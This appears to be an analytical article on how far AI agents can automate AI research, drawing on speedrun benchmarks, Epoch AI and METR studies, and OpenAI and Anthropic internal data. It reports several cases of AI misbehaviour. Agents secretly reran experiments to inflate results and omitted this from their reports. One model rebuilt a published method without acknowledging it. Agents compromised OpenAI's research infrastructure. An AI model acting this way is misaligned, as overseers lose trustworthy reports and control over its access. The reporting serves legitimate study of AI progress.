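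The grades also don't measure how useful an idea is. One of the four agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. But the contest doesn't record how much the agents cost, how often they failed or how closely people directed them.

### Comparing agents with people by cost

METR supplied some of that information in July by running agents on the speedrun itself. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR calculates it in four steps:

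1. Estimate the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together gave a 9.8% speedup. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled its answers up because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.
2. Run an agent from a fixed starting point. Each agent began with the code for record 78 and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, on both the language model and the graphics processors.
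3. Check the claimed improvements. Training times vary by chance, so METR ran each improved version more than 40 times.
4. Find the point where the agent has spent as much as people would have spent on the same speedup.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest expenditure horizon, $3,300. After spending that much, it had made training about 1.3% faster, an improvement that would also have cost about $3,300 in human labour. Its progress then nearly stopped, and its final code was about 1.5% faster than the starting code, while $10,000 of human labour would have bought a speedup of about 4%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent improvements disappeared when METR reran them.

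METR compares this pattern to apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks them quickly and cheaply but then runs out, and paying for a second agent with the same reach doesn't help. A person is slower but can climb to the higher apples. The comparison holds only if agents stop improving sooner than people do. If an agent's progress never slowed, the two costs might never cross, and the horizon would be undefined.

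The dollar figures depend heavily on how much it costs humans to produce a speedup. The horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120 if a 1% speedup costs $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR's estimate of $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out the earlier research that contributors drew on and the graphics processors they used. The agents' budget did include graphics processors, which took up 70 to 90% of it in most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would save money without making the agents' final versions much faster.

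Some of the agents' improvements would also be of little use to anyone else. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed them, described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reaches the processors, but rejected a trick that stopped updating part of the model just before the model reached the target. That trick depends on the exact target and would be fragile in any other setting.

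### Longer runs from an easier start

Agents did much better in a larger August experiment, described in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The company ran 18 models on another variant of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, mainly by improving the optimizer. The agents had no internet access and could use eight H200s, a successor to the H100, for up to nearly nine days. They started from a version that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600.

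Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. Time also mattered, since Fable 5 had closed only 41% of the gap after its first 24 hours.

Much of the difference from METR's result probably comes from the starting point. METR's agents began with code that people had improved 78 times, so few easy gains remained. Prime Intellect's agents began well behind the record, with many known kinds of improvement still available. None of them found a fundamentally new method, and the improvements that worked all resembled ones in the research literature.

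Most of the models proposed similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the method. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together.

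Prime Intellect had also given the agents a slightly exaggerated estimate of how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and most of the best runs were among these. A more accurate estimate helped because the gains were small, so an agent that misjudged the variation would discard real improvements or keep false ones.

The main weakness is that results vary widely between runs of the same model. Two runs could be 54 steps apart after a day, about 8% of the gap to the human record. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the published scores show what a model can do at its best.

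A human record can also improve quickly. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, Prime Intellect reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 had beaten the human record of 2,990 steps with 2,930. By August the human record was 2,600.

### Rediscovering a published method

The speedruns give agents a number to improve but don't require a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that does require one. Two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Claude Fable 5, had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after its initial training on text. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

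Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, more than 60 times what an expert could use in an eight-hour RE-Bench attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, while Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's figure rises to 35% if the calculation does not account for how much its method slowed training. Its gain seems to have come from copying methods it already knew.

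Both agents inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, even if the method is useless. In its records, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. Prime Intellect had ruled out this tactic by averaging eight runs with random seeds that the agents couldn't change.

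Epoch AI then tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So the agents had trouble making the method work even when they knew the idea.

SDPO is a high standard for comparison because it is a method that succeeded. Many human researchers would also fail to match it with 3,000 hours of processor time, and their failures would never appear as papers. SDPO is also only one method, so an agent might do better or worse on a different one.

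A newer benchmark covers more problems and gives agents more freedom but less time. Radar Digital's article *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 open machine-learning challenges from the developer Synthetic Sciences. Agents have 12 hours, and they design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

### Two unpublished research questions

The most open test so far gave agents no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions from two completed but unpublished papers. One asked how to control a language model's persona, the character it adopts, and the other how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it started with. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which an author of the original study reviewed as a conference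 submission.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had internet access. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional credit for GPUs. The human researchers had spent months on their own studies and used far more computing power, but they helped set the agents' budgets and considered them enough to make real progress on one question from each paper.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the data paper scored 1. Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found the writing very hard to follow.

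The engineering went far better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired a group of rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. People had to fix one bug in the agents' scaffold, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle. Of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

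The agents also started with good ideas but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. Both reviewers said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work, with more than 100 hours left. Its reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy", because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

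The agents could ask for feedback from AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, and never restarted with a different approach. Both agents ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the opposite problem and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Its paper had many of the same faults, but it used a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data.

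Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, the agents' AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, so the human reviewers' preferences probably don't explain the rejections.

The design may have made the agents' judgement look worse than it was. They had to submit a paper even if they had no worthwhile result, which may have encouraged them to present failed experiments as findings. The interpretation is also open to dispute. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and their collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on their early conclusions.

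### Where the research breaks down

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that agents can do the engineering, while Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still an obstacle. Both can be right, because an experiment can run without errors and still test an idea badly. If an agent picks a poor setting or makes a mistake that weakens the method without crashing the program, a good idea will look useless, as with Grok 4.5's abandoned technique. A benchmark of ordinary software tasks would rarely reveal this weakness. Its tests are meant to catch code that doesn't do its job, but in research nobody knows beforehand how well a correct version of a new method should perform.

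Agents have improved most clearly at tuning. The speedruns suggest that they can close much of the gap between an ordinary method and the best known one, but make only small gains on methods that people have heavily optimised. Companies have many systems that nobody has optimised as thoroughly as NanoGPT, so agents may be more useful there than METR's expenditure horizons suggest, even if they have no new ideas.

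The evidence on whether agents can invent methods is harder to interpret. No agent in these experiments produced an important new method, but some may have had good ideas and given up on them too early. The initial hypotheses in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were good, and AI systems have produced original ideas in mathematics.

One way to separate these explanations is to give the agent a good idea at the start. *Into the Unknown* (2026) does this by giving agents the research direction from the original paper's author, so if they still fail, a poor idea can't be the cause.

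Agents seem to be weak at judging results in all the open-ended tests, and METR's staff saw something similar when they asked models to design evaluations. Agents can often identify a fault, as their AI reviewers repeatedly did, but they are worse at deciding which faults matter enough to change the project. It is unclear how well the AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Including strong papers would be an easy way to test this.

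Agents may report their results more honestly on some tasks than on others. GPT-5.6 Sol hid its reruns in Epoch AI's test, but it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding when it worked on the data question. Having a score to beat may have led it to exaggerate in Epoch AI's test, but one run of each kind isn't enough to establish that.

A low score can also have causes other than a lack of ability. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The same limits may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test, though it still led Prime Intellect's speedrun. Scores can also depend on how evaluators describe the work. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks described as safety research, but about 16% on matched tasks described as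 capabilities research.

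## What do AI companies' own records show for each kind of work?

AI companies can observe agents doing real research, with live training runs, large shared codebases and requests that nobody wrote as a test. OpenAI has published the most detailed records, in two reports from September and November 2026. Anthropic and Google have published less, although METR has examined Anthropic's internal evidence.

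### What OpenAI's researchers ask agents to do

For its September report, OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents into the phases of Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

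OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which makes planning look like a small part of the work whether people or AI do it. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also writes that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

Interviews for the November report support the same conclusion, with one exception. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the initial training on text, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in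 ideas would last.

Agent activity at OpenAI has grown very quickly. Before June, the company's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and by October they averaged 5.7 per researcher. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

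Runtime is a poor measure of work done, since an agent that watches a training run overnight can add a workday of runtime while doing very little. Spending is a poor measure too. The median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, while runtime less than doubled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI listed more expensive models and changes in the models' behaviour among the possible causes.

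For troubleshooting experiments, the staff's own habits are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone grading the agents' answers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with this work. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they went instead. Agents have apparently taken over much of this troubleshooting.

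Researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so agents may not be the only cause of the increase.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. People find such questions hard to answer accurately. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

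OpenAI's data on researchers' effort are divided by subject, such as safety, and are less informative about kinds of work. Workweeks contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any area. OpenAI links this rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The figure doesn't show whether safety researchers now spend less time coding and more time choosing experiments.

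### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI checked whether agents succeed using what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that examines past sessions. For the September report, it grouped tasks by how long a person would probably take and counted only those where the classifier could establish what had happened. It also omitted from its chart any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

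Leaving out uncertain outcomes can bias the success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the classifier finds 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear cases. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases probably include many judgement tasks, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an interpretation of an experiment was right. So even a company's record of its own work may overrepresent tasks that a program could check.

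The task lengths are estimates too. If they are accurate only to within a factor of four, like most of METR's own guesses, a three-hour task could be placed in any group from 45 minutes to 12 hours. Each group then contains tasks of many different actual lengths, which makes success appear to fall more slowly with length than it does.

OpenAI published its second report on November 18. It updated its method and reported unassisted success, meaning that the agent finished the task with no human intervention:

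| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates aren't comparable with September's because the method changed. Unassisted success is also a strict standard for everyday work. If a researcher interrupts an agent to add a request they forgot, the task no longer counts as unassisted, even if the agent was doing well.

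### Monitoring runs and writing inference code

The November report also compares types of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved inference code, which runs finished models and serves them to users. An average of the two rates would hide this difference.

In these results, agents are better at monitoring than at inference code, even though all four benchmarks compared earlier test coding directly and none directly tests monitoring. The contributors to ZGCM-1 also rated monitoring as one of the most automated parts of their project. A benchmark that consists mostly of coding therefore doesn't necessarily overstate how good agents are at research as a whole.

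However, the two rates may measure quite different achievements. If three quarters of the training runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right 75% of the time, so a research team would care much more about how many of the real faults the agent finds. Inference code usually has to run very fast and fit into a large shared codebase, and METR's reviewers found that even working solutions in such codebases needed more work.

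The tasks may also differ in length. If a typical monitoring task takes a person 20 minutes and a typical piece of inference code takes six hours, agents would do better at monitoring even if the two kinds of work were equally hard for their length. Success rates broken down by both type of work and task length would show whether length explains the difference.

### Researchers choose what to delegate

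Researchers at a company choose which tasks to give an agent, and their choices change as they learn what it can do, whereas a benchmark's tasks stay the same from one model to the next unless the evaluators change them. OpenAI warns that these changing choices may have affected its results, so improvement may not explain all of the rise from 23% to 46%.

The rates for monitoring and inference code show how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent never improves and always succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If researchers delegate only these two kinds of task, its overall success rate is 30% when monitoring makes up a tenth of them and 52% when it makes up half. That 22-point increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported, and monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August.

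Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide an improvement. Suppose an agent's success rate on familiar tasks rises from 40% to 60%, but half of researchers' requests are now for tasks they would not have delegated before, at which the agent succeeds 20% of the time. Its overall success rate stays at 40%. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length corrects for the increase in length but not for the shift to higher-level tasks.

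OpenAI's working conditions also changed between March and October. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with many more restrictions, which forced teams to reorganise their work. Researchers may therefore have asked agents for different things in October than in March, even if the agents' abilities had not changed.

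Agents probably did improve, because over the same months they also got much better at METR's tasks, which the agents' users did not choose. OpenAI could estimate how much of its own increase comes from better agents by running current agents on a saved sample of requests from March.

The success rate also excludes tasks that researchers do themselves. If researchers delegate a third of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents complete 46% of those, agents complete only 15% of all tasks of that length. Agents might complete some of the rest if asked. But researchers presumably keep many of those tasks because they expect agents to fail, so the success rate on them would probably be lower.

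### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic avoids part of this problem by starting with its research work as a whole. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this research work AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale of automation.

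In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means level 4 on the scale, where a person mainly supervises. In one case, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but no work was fully autonomous.

The rise from 1% to 26% may look more sudden than the underlying change. If a kind of work takes 10% of staff time and its rating rises from 3 to 4, the index rises by ten points, even if Claude's contribution was already just below the threshold. The index also weights tasks by human working time, so quick but important decisions hardly count.

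The ratings are another weakness, because Claude assesses its own contribution from written records. Those records may describe an agent's coding in detail but leave out the conversation in which staff decided what it should code. The index would then overstate how much of the whole process Claude leads.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the closest look outsiders have had at an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, doing work equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

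METR's conclusion that the pace of progress has roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks. It relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first would mean that Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than it looks, because low earlier scores would exaggerate its recent growth.

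METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate of progress, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. But nobody ran a controlled experiment, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR therefore published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help its competitors. That is plausible, but the details most likely to help competitors are those that would show which parts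 of research have sped up.

The redactions also affected Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

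In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report for one of its models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's estimate, because Google assessed its whole research process, while METR's estimate covers only progress on well-specified tasks at a different company.

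### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what agents can do in real research. He puts the benchmark-based horizon of the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours and compares it with internal 80% horizons. The benchmark figure is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

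When Naam instead matches the benchmark estimates to the models each company was using, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario are 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a program can score. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no internal data at the time.

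Naam's article lists three objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he converts into METR-style horizons, may not be the right measure. But METR's direct tests produce a similar gap, so the conversion can't be the main cause of the gap. If leading models have a 50% horizon of about a working week and an 80% horizon of about eight hours, the 80% horizon is still 40 times as long as Naam's figure of 12 minutes for OpenAI.

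Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best models from any company, but not the 33-fold ratio, where the models match. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can calculate the same horizon for it. Anthropic's automation index can't be used instead, because it measures how much of the work AI leads, not how often AI succeeds.

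The third objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or an idea is wrong. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. Any real agent would then have an 80% horizon of zero, however good it was at the other tasks.

### Do the two horizons measure the same thing?

The success rates in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. Suppose the typical task in each group is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the first group and 5.7 hours for the second. With METR's formula, October's success rates of 46% and 35% then give a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply.

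The 80% horizon is very sensitive to small errors because it is estimated by extending a curve based on tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the success rate on the longer tasks were two percentage points higher or lower, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from about 10 to 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

The choice of success rate also affects how fast the horizon grows. March's rates give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Naam's claim that the gap is widening fast depends on using the 80% horizon.

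Impossible requests would explain about half of the gap at 80% if they made up 15% of the total:

| Assumption | OpenAI's 50% horizon | METR's is longer by | OpenAI's 80% horizon | METR's is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests are possible | 2.2 hours | 18 times | 16 minutes | 29 times |
| 15% are impossible | 3.5 hours | 11 times | 34 minutes | 14 times |

The 15% is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't published the true share. METR has much less of this problem because it tests its tasks beforehand and removes or repairs faulty ones.

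A larger difference may be whose hours the two horizons count. METR's times are for newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's comparison. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human would take". If that means a researcher who already knows the code, 2.2 hours of that person's time could be 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, and the top of that range matches METR's horizon of a full working week. The difference in familiarity could therefore account for most or all of the gap at 50%, but the ratio comes from only a handful of issues, too few to establish that it does.

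The remaining differences mostly make OpenAI's horizon shorter. METR gives agents complete instructions, while a researcher may leave out something that colleagues would know. METR also never interrupts an agent, whereas OpenAI's researchers can step in, and the task then no longer counts as unassisted. The choice of tasks could lengthen or shorten the horizon, depending on whether researchers delegate the tasks that suit agents or the ones they find tedious.

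The two horizons therefore share a unit but measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how far METR's chart is wrong. METR's horizon measures agents' ability on carefully prepared tasks. OpenAI's is closer to what a manager needs to know, which is how often a researcher can hand over a task as it comes up and not have to return to it. Naam's criticism is strongest against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon of a month or a year as the point at which agents can take over research projects of that length. At OpenAI in October, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

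## Which kinds of task would have to improve for research to speed up?

Agents speed up some parts of research much more than others. How much research speeds up overall depends on how long each part takes and on whether rapid progress in one part can make up for slow progress in another.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers calculate such effects with Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If each task type takes a share a of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

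1 / (a₁/s₁ + a₂/s₂ + …)

Suppose a research team spends 40% of its time on Build, 20% on Run, 15% on Analyze, 15% on Decide and Design together, and 10% on Communicate. These shares are illustrative, but Owen's interviewees also spend far more time on engineering than on choosing a direction. If agents make Build ten times as fast, a 100-day project takes 64 days, with four spent on Build and 60 on everything else. The whole project is then about 1.56 times as fast.

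| Ten times as fast | Speedup | Build | Run | Analyze | Decide and Design | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 40% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Build | 1.56 | 6% | 31% | 23% | 23% | 16% |
| Build and Run | 2.2 | 9% | 4% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Everything except Decide and Design | 4.3 | 17% | 9% | 6% | 64% | 4% |

The percentages show how the team divides its remaining time after each improvement and which improvement would help most next. At the start, doubling the speed of Build would make the project 25% faster, while doubling the speed of Decide and Design would make it only 8% faster. In the last row, doubling the speed of Decide and Design would make the project 47% faster, while doubling the speed of Build again would make it only 9% faster.

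Speeding up any one phase soon stops helping much. If Build became 20 times as fast instead of 10, the speedup in the second row would rise only from 1.56 to 1.61. Even if everything except Decide and Design took no time at all, the project would be only 6.7 times as fast.

Amdahl's law covers only time, so it leaves out the value of better decisions. If better choices raised the share of the team's projects that succeed from a half to three quarters, the team would produce 50% more useful results without doing any task faster. That is nearly as much as it would gain from making Build ten times as fast.

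### Reorganising and checking work

The calculation assumes that the team keeps doing the same tasks in the same way. If working with agents made Communicate unnecessary, the speedup in the third row would rise from 2.2 to 2.8. A team could also overlap tasks it used to do one after another, such as by preparing the next experiment while the last one runs.

Time spent checking an agent's work reduces the speedup. Suppose an agent takes six minutes to do Build work that used to take a person an hour, and a person then spends 15 minutes checking it. The overall speedup from faster Build work falls from 1.56 to 1.35. With the same checking, even an agent that worked instantly would give only 1.43.

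Failures reduce the speedup even more. If half of the agent's attempts fail and a person has to redo them from scratch, the speedup is only 1.06. Doubling the agent's speed would raise the speedup to 1.09, but raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would raise it to 1.28. A team in this position would therefore gain much more from an agent that is more reliable on ordinary coding tasks than from a faster one.

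### When one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law also assumes that more of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. In an analysis of Anthropic's code output, Kwa (2026) illustrates this case with shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and the opposite case with margarine, which can replace butter.

Suppose code and other work each make up half of a researcher's output, and the researcher now produces eight times as much code but no more of anything else. If extra code is useful only with a matching increase in other work, total output doesn't rise. If code can fully replace other work, output rises to 4.5 times its old level, the average of eight and one. Economists often use an intermediate case called a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output rises to about 2.8 times its old level (8^0.5).

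The choice between these cases matters as much as the size of the improvement. In the Cobb-Douglas case, making Build and Run ten times as fast would make the team's research 4.0 times as fast (10^0.6) instead of 2.2 times.

If agents make experiments easier to code, researchers can partly make up for poor judgement about which ideas to test by testing more of them. A researcher whose ideas work 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and one whose ideas work 10% of the time can reach about the same chance with ten. But ten experiments take more than three times as much computing power as three, and someone still has to recognise which one worked.

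Anthropic's code output suggests that substitution is possible in practice. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every piece of code still needed a matching amount of other work, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. Kwa therefore rules out the strict version of the shoe case and calculates what an eightfold rise would mean in other cases:

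| How code and other work combine | Coding is faster by | Time now spent coding | Researcher's overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to shoes | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Closer to butter and margarine | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The overall speedup hardly changes from row to row. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them much more time for everything else.

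The assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be is weak. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this with a rough central estimate would reduce the speedup to a factor of about two. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or write it because working with agents is fun. Kwa's central estimate is a speedup of 2.5 times from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

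### Adding computing power

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making researchers faster has less effect on AI progress than on their own work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a simple formula, by Ryan Greenblatt, for the speed of algorithmic progress:

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If researchers did everything four times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers wouldn't affect, so overall progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast.

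Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to be to double overall progress vary widely. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3 times, and the same article puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April, implied roughly 40. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that four to nine times would be enough at first. After months of faster progress, the easiest ideas would be gone, and researchers might need to be about ten times as fast to keep up the pace.

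These figures refer to researchers who think, write, code and hold meetings faster. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to living ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve far less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Redwood Research similarly warns that AI can do 90% of a company's work without making its researchers close to ten times as fast. Some of that work may be low-value tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

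Limited computing power can also leave a team waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose a project spends 30% of its time waiting and 70% on the team's usual tasks. Making every task except Decide and Design ten times as fast would then speed up the project by a factor of about 2.2, half as much as it would without the waiting.

### Is automating engineering enough?

Faster engineering alone could speed up research a lot because engineering takes up so much of researchers' time. Kwa estimates that coding agents have already more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can do, even without help on other tasks. But under Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.5 times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast, a gain that a company could easily notice but that is well short of a doubling.

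METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, forecasts much larger gains as automation continues. It applies Amdahl's law in its simplest form. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks in almost no time and people do the rest, labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Kwa guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times. In the model, f rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and algorithms improve, and passes 99% in 2032 in the median simulation.

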